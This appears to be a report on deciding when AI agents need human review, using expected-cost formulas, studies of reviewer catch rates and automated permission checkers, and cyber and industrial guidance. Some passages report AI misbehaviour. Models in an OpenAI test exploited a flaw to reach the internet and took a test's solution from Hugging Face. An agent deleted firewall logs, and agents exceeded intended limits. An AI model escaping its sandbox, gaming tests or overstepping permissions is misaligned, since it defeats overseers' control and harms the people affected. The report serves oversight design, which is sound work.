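Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a rating such as "low" or "medium" in each cell. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they interpret the categories differently.

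For example, suppose the shop counts error rates above 5% as high and losses above $500 as high. It rates an action class as medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. (The figures are invented.)

| Action class | Error rate | Loss per error | Matrix rating | Average loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a small invoice | 4% | $400 | Low | $16 |
| Send a payment reminder | 6% | $50 | Medium | $3 |
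| Renew a supplier contract | 0.1% | $2,000 | Medium | $2 |

If the shop followed the matrix, it would supervise reminders and renewals more closely than invoices, even though the average loss from an invoice is more than five times as high. Cox showed that when frequent errors tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst errors.

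Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally much rarer. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox's criticism would suggest. But the matrix rated the real infections in the right order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. It produced clear errors only when the researchers added hypothetical infections. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

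Other researchers are more critical of risk matrices. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave the same leisure hazards vastly different ratings, even after long reflection. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. According to *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, a review in *Safety Science*, researchers have paid relatively little attention to showing uncertainty in such diagrams. Leaving out uncertainty is a particular problem for AI agents, because an agent with 20 clean cases could end up in the same cell as one with 2,000.

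A better matrix design can help a little. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. People understood a matrix better when its labels rose as steeply as the risks did, as with 1, 5, 25 and 125 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a matrix did not always work better than a paragraph of text. An organisation that uses a matrix can also check its ratings by multiplying a typical error rate by a typical loss for each action class, as in the table above, and seeing whether the results fall in the same order.

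### Expected cost

The same multiplication can help decide whether a review is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the agent makes an error, L the loss from an error, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the average loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L to the errors that the reviewer misses. The review is therefore worth its cost when

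p × L × d > c.

Each of the criteria affects one or more of these numbers:

| Number | What affects it | How the shop can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability of an error | Novelty and ambiguity raise it; a good record lowers it and makes it better known | Reviewed cases of the same kind |
| L, loss from an error | Severity, and how much of the harm someone can undo | The money and effort that an error would cost everyone affected, after any recovery |
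| d, catch rate | The time available, and how well the reviewer knows the task | Tests of the reviewer |
| c, cost of a review | How long the review takes and what the delay costs | Review time multiplied by the hourly wage, plus the cost of waiting |

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also calculates the cost of review from time and wages. The cost should include harm from mistaken rejections too. If reviewers wrongly block 1% of correct payments and each mistake costs $50 in late fees, that adds about $0.50 to c.

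*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule as for asking questions: an agent should pass a case to a human when p exceeds c/L. This rule leaves out the catch rate because it assumes that the human is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability, so an agent should ask more readily when the reviewer is more reliable, errors do more harm and asking takes fewer resources. Lonkar's version uses the errors that remain after review instead of those the reviewer catches, and it shows that some reviews are never worthwhile. For example, a review that costs $4 and catches 60% of errors costs more than it saves if an error costs less than $4 / 0.6 = $6.67, even if the agent is always wrong.

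Time affects d because a review that comes too late prevents nothing. If 37% of reviews come too late, as with the 150-second hold, a catch rate of 60% falls to 38%. For a later audit, d should count only the errors that someone can still correct.

### Counting each fact once

A rule that combines criteria can easily count the same fact twice. Suppose the agent's record shows that it gets 3% of a certain kind of payment wrong. If each error loses the shop $300 and a review catches 60% of errors, a review is worth 0.03 × $300 × 0.6 = $5.40, more than its $4 cost. If the shop then halves that value because it trusts the agent, it counts the record twice, since the trust is based on the same record as the 3%. The review then appears to be worth only $2.70, and the shop wrongly drops it.

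The same mistake can make oversight too strict. A new kind of payment usually has few reviewed cases, so a score that adds points for novelty and again for uncertain reliability may count the same lack of evidence twice. The error rate may also already account for ambiguous requests, if they were as common in the test sample as in normal work.

The UK guidance on multi-criteria analysis advises that performance on one criterion should not directly cause performance on another. One warning sign is that people asked to score one criterion say "it depends on" another. But the guidance does not recommend removing a criterion just because its scores are correlated with another's. For example, new tasks are often ambiguous, but an agent can also misread a familiar request.

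Some facts should count toward two variables because they affect each one separately. If a task is new to both the agent and the reviewer, p goes up because the agent makes more errors, and d goes down because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

### A worked example for the payments agent

Suppose an error in a small payment costs the shop $300, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a review costs $4, or six minutes at $40 an hour. A review is worthwhile only if

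p > $4 / ($300 × 0.6) = 2.2%.

By the 3/n rule, the shop needs about 135 thoroughly checked cases with no errors to rule out an error rate that high. If it relied on ordinary reviews, which catch only 60% of errors, it would need 225.

This is more cautious than the formula requires, because the formula uses the average estimate of p, not the highest plausible one. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, the average estimate after n clean cases would be 1/(n + 2), which drops below 2.2% after 44 cases. The other 91 reviews would cost about $360. That is a reasonable price for better evidence if the agent will make thousands more payments, but not if it will make only 50.

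For the $40,000 payments, suppose that p is 0.2%, the catch rate is still 60%, and a more careful review costs $15. The review is worth

0.002 × $40,000 × 0.6 = $48,

so it saves the shop $33 per payment on average. The agent's error rate is less than a tenth of the 2.2% threshold for small payments, but the loss is so much larger that review is still worthwhile.

Now suppose that d is only 0.136, so the reviewer catches about one error in seven. The review is then worth $11, less than the $15 it costs. But if the shop dropped it, it would still lose an average of $80 per payment to the agent's errors, so it should look for a better review instead. For example, the reviewer could phone the supplier on a known number to confirm the bank details. If this review cost $30 but caught 70% of errors, it would be worth $56.

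### When reviewers have limited time

When more actions pass the test than people can review, the shop should start with those that have the highest p × L × d / c, which is the harm prevented per dollar of review. A review of a $40,000 payment prevents $48 of harm for $15, or $3.20 per dollar. A review of a small payment with an error rate of 3% prevents $5.40 for $4, or $1.35 per dollar, so it can wait.

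*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. Reviewers had time to check 20% of the answers. One method ranked answers by the estimated probability of an error. The other multiplied that probability by how serious the error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Both methods found about the same number of wrong answers, but the second found about 102 correctable ones, compared with 43 for the first.

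It also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of these were hard to correct. In one run, it selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The researchers created the errors themselves and used fixed rules to decide which ones were correctable, so the size of the benefit may differ with real reviewers. A reviewer often only has to refuse a wrong payment, so the shop should estimate how likely she is to notice an error, not how easily she could fix it.

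The catch rate can also depend on how many actions need review. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, her catch rate fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%. When she reviewed all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including those the software did not send her. These figures follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, not from measurements of real people. Still, they show why the shop cannot estimate d on a quiet day and assume it will stay the same when the number of reviews doubles.

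Lonkar treats reviewers' capacity as a fixed limit. If no confidence threshold keeps both the error rate and the number of reviews within their limits, the agent is not ready to work unattended. The shop would then have to hire more reviewers, improve the agent or give it less to do, rather than accept more errors because its staff are busy.

### Whether the agent can apply the rule itself

An agent could in principle do this calculation before each action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight AI models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act on the prediction or pass the case to a human. GPT-5-mini passed about half of the cases to a human when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano passed about half when it was 91%. If an error is four times as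 bad as asking a human, a model should act when the accuracy is above 75% and ask when it is below.

Telling the models about the costs did not always help. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. After further training on worked examples of the calculation, it was almost always right. But when the researchers stopped telling it how accurate its predictions were, it made up figures, and its score fell to about 84%.

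These were mostly small or older models, and current ones may do better. The arithmetic seems to be the easy part. The surrounding software can apply the rule more safely than the agent can, using error rates from reviewed cases. The agent can still ask for a review that the rule does not require.

### Hard mixes

Some actions are high on one criterion and low on another. A simple rule can easily get these wrong.

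Suppose the payments agent starts sorting emails from Polish suppliers into folders. The task is new, and the agent may misfile 30% of the emails, but each mistake costs only a dollar of time to fix. If the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, checking an email saves an average of 18 cents, so a gate that stops every new task would waste the reviewer's time here. The shop should still check a few emails, because its estimate of the harm is also new and could be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues similarly distinguish risk from complexity, and recommend that people and AI develop ideas together on complex but low-risk work such as brainstorming.

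An error in a familiar task can be catastrophic. Suppose the agent has prepared the monthly payroll correctly for years, but an error could send $2 million to the wrong accounts. Even if p is only 1 in 50,000, a review that catches 60% of errors is worth $24. The shop would need 150,000 clean payrolls to show that p is that low, so no realistic record could justify dropping the review. A reviewer who has seen only correct payrolls may also stop looking closely. For simple work with rare but serious errors, such as dispensing medicines, Afroogh and colleagues recommend strict human oversight and robust fail-safes. The payroll software could, for example, block any total more than 10% above the previous month's.

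When an action is both urgent and irreversible, a reviewer may not have time to catch an error. Suppose a shop receives an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account and needs $40,000 within ten minutes. Because d is close to zero, a quick review has almost no value under the formula. But the formula only compares paying with and without a review, and the shop can also wait. If there is a 5% chance that the email is a fraud, paying at once costs $2,000 on average, while holding the payment until someone has phoned the supplier may cost a $100 late fee.

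### When the loss is too large or too uncertain

The shop will rarely know p and L exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. If the error rate for $40,000 payments is between 0.1% and 1%, a review that catches 60% of errors is worth between $24 and $240, which is more than $15 even at the low end.

In other cases, the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose the agent might publish the bank details of the shop's suppliers by mistake. The probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the loss from $10,000 to $10 million, so a review could be worth less than a cent or as much as $600. Choosing a figure in the middle would make the answer look precise without making it more reliable. The shop should use a gate instead, or stop the agent from publishing anything.

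Averages are also a poor guide to losses that the shop could not survive. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5 million costs $50 on average, the same as a 1 in 100 chance of losing $5,000. The shop could recover from losing $5,000, but losing $5 million might bankrupt it, so it has good reason to pay more than $50 to remove the risk of the larger loss.

Some harms have no agreed monetary value, so Turan assigns penalty points to mistakes instead. The software gets 50 points for allowing an action it should have blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. With these values, the policy with the lowest total was to ask a human about almost everything. A smaller gap between the highest and lowest penalties could have led to a different policy, so whoever chooses the points largely decides how much oversight there will be.

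That person may not be the one harmed. The shop pays for reviews, while a supplier whose bank details leak bears much of the loss, so the shop has an incentive to estimate L too low. Someone who represents the people affected should help set the figure. If an action could violate their rights, a low average loss does not make it acceptable.

### Turning the calculation into gates

The shop does not have to choose only one method. It can use the formula to decide where the gates should be and let the software enforce them. With an error rate of 0.2%, a catch rate of 60% and a review cost of $15, a review is worthwhile if the possible loss is more than

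$15 / (0.002 × 0.6) = $12,500.

If an error could lose the whole payment, the shop can require approval for every payment above that amount. The complete rule for the payments agent might be:

1. Refuse any type of payment that no rule covers, and any request to change a supplier's bank details. A person handles these.
2. Hold payrolls, payments above $12,500, first payments to new suppliers and ambiguous requests for approval.
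3. Hold small payments too, until a reviewer has thoroughly checked 135 in a row without finding an error.
4. Make all other payments at once, and have someone audit a random 5%.

The shop should recalculate the limit when the evidence changes. If the audits show that the error rate has risen to 1%, the limit falls to $2,500. The shop also needs a daily limit on the total each supplier can receive without approval. Otherwise, someone could avoid approval by splitting a $40,000 invoice into four invoices of $10,000.

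## Checking that the human reviewer catches errors

The shop's rule for its payments agent assumes that a reviewer catches 60% of errors. If she approves payments by habit, her catch rate is close to zero, and the shop spends $15 on each review for almost nothing. The shop could even be worse off than with no review, because managers who see in the records that a person approved every large payment may feel safe raising the daily limits.

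Automation bias and approval fatigue can both cause a reviewer to miss errors. Approval fatigue builds up over dozens of harmless requests, so sending fewer should reduce it. This may do little about automation bias, which can affect the very first request.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the AI classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

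| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

(Anthropic reported the 800, the 6 and the totals for each kind of check; the other figures follow by subtraction.)

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a person behind the automated check would have stopped few additional commands in this experiment.

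Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the beginning.

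The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so a developer whose own database is at risk may read commands more carefully than they did. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it wants customers to let its agents run for longer. It did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Even so, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

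### What users do on real projects

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

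Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

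Some approval prompts are impossible to judge, however carefully someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

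### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

People did much better in three other experiments:

- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, in sessions of about 11 minutes on average. Some of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages.
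- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. The faults in the table below were silent, meaning that the code still passed the automatic checks provided.

| Experiment | How common the errors were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
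| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent faults in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with a basic prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

People caught the fewest errors in the experiments where errors were rarest. The experiments also differed in the people, the tasks and how hard the errors were to spot, so rarity may not be the only reason. But it makes sense that someone who has just seen a bad request will look harder at the next one. If only one in 500 of the shop's large payments is wrong, the reviewer will probably catch fewer than 60% of the errors.

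Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance. In 79% of the cases where participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In Yan's experiment, people felt equally in control under three arrangements, including one in which they let through most of the actions that went beyond the task.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

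Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person supervising it gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. As the agent improves, she has to step in less often and is less prepared when she must. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

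Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train their agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve any work that comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, the next version may learn to write more such summaries. Approval rates would then rise even if the work got no better.

The evidence for inattention during a session is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on sustained AI use, developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. None of this directly measures how approving agents' actions for months affects people. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching faults, but they tested only 36 people in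 a single session, so they could easily have missed a gradual decline.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues rightly reply that following and authorising an agent's actions as they happen is much harder than judging a search result, but people can still improve. In the Python experiment, participants caught 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice and feedback may both have helped.

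Even an attentive expert can miss an error by checking only the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was within the permitted margin, so it passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after the scientists found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed.

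Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh give the example of a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about US presidents' birthplaces. The lead researcher in the laboratory had a quicker check for another task, tracking a walking fly's legs. The left and right legs should move alternately, so he plotted both and could see at a glance if something was badly wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if every label were one frame out, which could happen if the agent confused a programming language that numbers video frames from 0 with one that numbers them from 1.

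Passi and Singh conclude that a reviewer can intervene effectively only if she understands the agent's limits, can see the relevant actions and has real control over them. Otherwise, she may take the blame for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. Their cases come from one laboratory and show what can go wrong but not how often. Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors, so the two works are not independent.

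### The case for automated checks

If people stop reading routine requests, it seems sensible to have software check them and save human attention for decisions that need it. Software does not get tired and can check every action. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that recorded where each file's contents came from and compared every action with the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, one agent completed 6 of 120 harmful tasks instead of 52, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100.

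But automated checks make mistakes too. As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

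Consent was also the main difficulty in an outside test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files. The requests often left out a limit, such as deleting only the user's own files. The automated checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. Using a stronger model did not reliably help.

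Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no actions outside the limits. The researchers took the added rules from the answer key, so these results are a best case, but they suggest that a clear instruction can prevent more errors than a better checker.

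Automated checks are well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands, but an action that depends on an unwritten rule may need a reviewer who knows the rule. For example, a shop's bookkeeper might know that one supplier never wants to be paid before the end of the month, even if nobody has entered that in the software.

Examining one important change is very different from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day, so Anthropic's advice that people should personally review high-stakes changes to live systems is consistent with its testers catching so little. The study did not measure how well people do at such careful reviews, so an organisation that relies on them should test how well its own reviewers do.

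### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops. The shop could base them on real mistakes, such as a changed bank account or a duplicate invoice, and insert them at random times. The software must block a planted payment even if the reviewer approves it.

Suppose she reviews 150 payment requests a day and one in 100 contains a planted error. After about 13 working days, she has seen 20 planted errors. If she caught 12, her catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it may be precise enough to decide whether her reviews are worth their cost. With an error rate of 0.2%, the shop loses an average of $80 per $40,000 payment without a review, so a $15 review is worth its cost if she catches more than $15 / $80 ≈ 19% of errors. If she caught only 3 of the 20, the range would be 3% to 38%, which includes 19%, so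 the shop would need more tests.

Planted errors overestimate a reviewer's catch rate if they are easier to spot than real errors, or so frequent that the reviewer starts looking for them. They also test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or more training. If reviewers are punished for missing planted errors, they have a reason to warn each other about the tests.

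IMDA recommends monitoring the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean reviewers approve everything, but it may also mean the agent is good. If 1% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a careless one approves 100%. The override rate is more informative when the shop also knows the agent's error rate. If an independent check of a random sample finds errors in 4% of the agent's proposals and the reviewer rejects only 1%, she is catching at most a quarter of the errors. A rejection target would only encourage her to reject good payments.

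Response times can also reveal careless approvals. If a proper check takes six minutes and the reviewer approves a payment in five seconds, she has not done the check. A long response time is much weaker evidence of a careful check, because she may have been away from her desk. In the Python experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code. Counting clicks and keystrokes could be even more misleading. When participants dealt with the fault, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it.

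Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer when the agent's work is more complex. They also warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and may stop working once they become targets. A reviewer who knows the shop flags fast approvals can open a payment, wait a minute and approve it without reading it.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. But if everyone else approves by habit, the reviewer who differs may be the only one doing the job properly, so the shop should examine some of her decisions before concluding that she reviews poorly.

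### Making errors easier to catch

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to help people catch more errors. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model handled eight harmless actions itself, leaving people to decide on 10 instead of 18. They stopped 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% when they reviewed all 18. In another version, people wrote their own rules in advance and stopped only 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" instead of "never", and then approved two-thirds of these actions when the agent asked. A session with 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much, so fewer requests could still help people who face hundreds.

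Software should also be cautious about turning repeated approvals into a permanent rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of action may be tired rather than happy to allow it. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting a single action or the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, an agent may try a slightly different version of the same bad idea, and the override rate would count each refusal as a separate error.

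Better information made a larger difference. Many agents show only a single line of code when they ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" without context leaves users "essentially guessing". Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same kinds of request, with 20 people using each. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file that looked harmless and contained the full invoice data.

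| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

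Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The summary's further benefit could be due to chance, and the summary made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. Because each review took twice as long as with a short description, a reviewer with a long queue would stop fewer unsafe requests per hour, about 41 instead of 50 at these rates. The shop would therefore have to combine better explanations with fewer requests or more reviewers.

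A wrong summary can also mislead people, and the experiment included only correct ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend building the summary from the software's record of what happened, not from the agent's own account, and linking each statement to the evidence. For the payments agent, the request might read, "This $40,000 payment goes to an account that the supplier has never used before." The reviewer could then open the supplier's previous payments to check.

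Reviewing plans may be a better use of attention than approving single steps, since a plan shows what the steps are for. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But the 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors, because users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach. An agent may depart from the plan after someone approves it, so the software should compare the agent's actions with the plan and ask for approval again if they differ.

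Finally, the reviewer needs to understand the work. In the Python experiment, beginners dealt with 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced ones with 57%. The groups were small, and even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five faults, so expertise alone isn't enough. Expertise may also become harder to find, because junior staff no longer learn how a process works when agents do the routine parts, as the analyst Fern Halper warns in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the task themselves without AI.

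An expert may still approve a bad payment if refusing it would get her into trouble. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, told TechTarget that reviewers must be able to stop an action without being penalised. The shop should not judge her by how many payments she clears per hour, or let anyone approve a payment if their bonus depends on it.

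## Applying the criteria in cyber defence, industry, the military and EU law

A shop can usually hold a doubtful payment until someone checks it, because the worst result of waiting is a late fee. Waiting is much more dangerous for a company with an intruder in its network or a warship with a missile approaching. A water plant or a police force often has time to wait, but its errors can poison people or lead to a wrongful arrest. All six criteria apply in each of these settings, though one or two usually determine the rule for human oversight.

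### Cyber defence: how hard an action is to undo

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to extend an agent's access and independence in steps. They recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

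An agent should need a human's approval for any action where an error would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

One of their scenarios shows why. An organisation lets an agent change files on all its devices to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent had been left to decide when to ask a human, it could easily have treated the deletion as routine maintenance. Under the agencies' rules, the software would hold any request to delete logs until a human had reviewed it, and the agent would have no write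 access to the logs.

The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well when the stakes are high. This saves human attention, but agents built on the same model may all miss the same problem. The guidance gives no figures for separating moderate from high stakes, so each organisation has to set its own threshold.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice after an incident at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was running, used it to help reach the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models, to get the test's solution. The incident shows that a capable agent can get past a barrier its operators are relying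 on, which supports the directorate's advice to use several overlapping controls. It does not show how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour.

The same statement describes agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and calls for clear approval points for higher-risk activities. These aims conflict during an attack, because the intruder can continue while an analyst reads an approval request. For the same reason, the agencies' general advice that an uncertain agent should stop and call a human is less safe here than elsewhere.

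When an agent must act before a human can review the case, it can choose a reversible action, as the shop's agent did when it froze a hijacked account instead of closing it. If an agent sees a laptop contacting a server that criminals use, it should disconnect the laptop immediately, because a false alarm only wastes some of an employee's time, while a delay could let an intruder reach the customer database. But it should let an analyst decide whether to wipe the laptop, because wiping destroys evidence, and waiting does no further harm once the laptop is off the network.

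The company's procedure might be:

1. The agent reads alerts and gathers evidence without approval.
2. It disconnects up to five laptops an hour at once, and an analyst reviews each case within 30 minutes.
3. It needs prior approval to disconnect a server, reset a system, wipe a device or send data outside.
4. It cannot delete logs or change its own permissions.
5. If nobody responds, the laptops stay disconnected and the software alerts a second analyst.

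The limit of five is there because an attacker could fake the signs of an infection to make the agent cut off the whole company. But a real attack may spread to 50 laptops within minutes, so someone who can raise the limit quickly has to be on call.

### Industrial control: how much harm an error could do

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on using AI in these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Severity matters most in this setting because, although a plant can correct a valve setting in seconds, it cannot undo an explosion.

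The guidance covers all kinds of AI, including older prediction models and agents. CISA names several risks, including that an AI's model of the process may drift from reality over time and that AI may lead to a safety process being bypassed. The agencies are especially wary of large language models and advise against using them to make safety decisions.

Plants can keep the benefits of AI by separating advice from control. Consider a water plant that adds chlorine to kill bacteria. Too little leaves the water unsafe, and too much can make people ill. With invented figures, the arrangement could work like this:

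1. The plant's control system sends a copy of its sensor readings to the AI. The connection carries data outwards only, so neither the AI nor anyone who breaks into it can send commands back.
2. The AI recommends raising the dose from 2.0 to 2.3 milligrams per litre and shows the readings behind this.
3. An operator compares the recommendation with a separate measurement and, if she agrees, enters the new dose herself.
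4. The ordinary controller rejects any dose outside a range of 1.5 to 3.0, whoever enters it.
5. A separate safety device, which does not use the AI or the controller, shuts off the chlorine pump if the level reaches 4.0.

If the AI fails, the plant simply continues at the last dose while the operator runs it as she did before.

Steps 4 and 5 matter because an operator who has seen hundreds of harmless recommendations may start accepting every one, which in effect gives the AI control. The controller's limits still apply when she is tired, but they can't catch a wrong dose that falls within them, so she has to keep checking.

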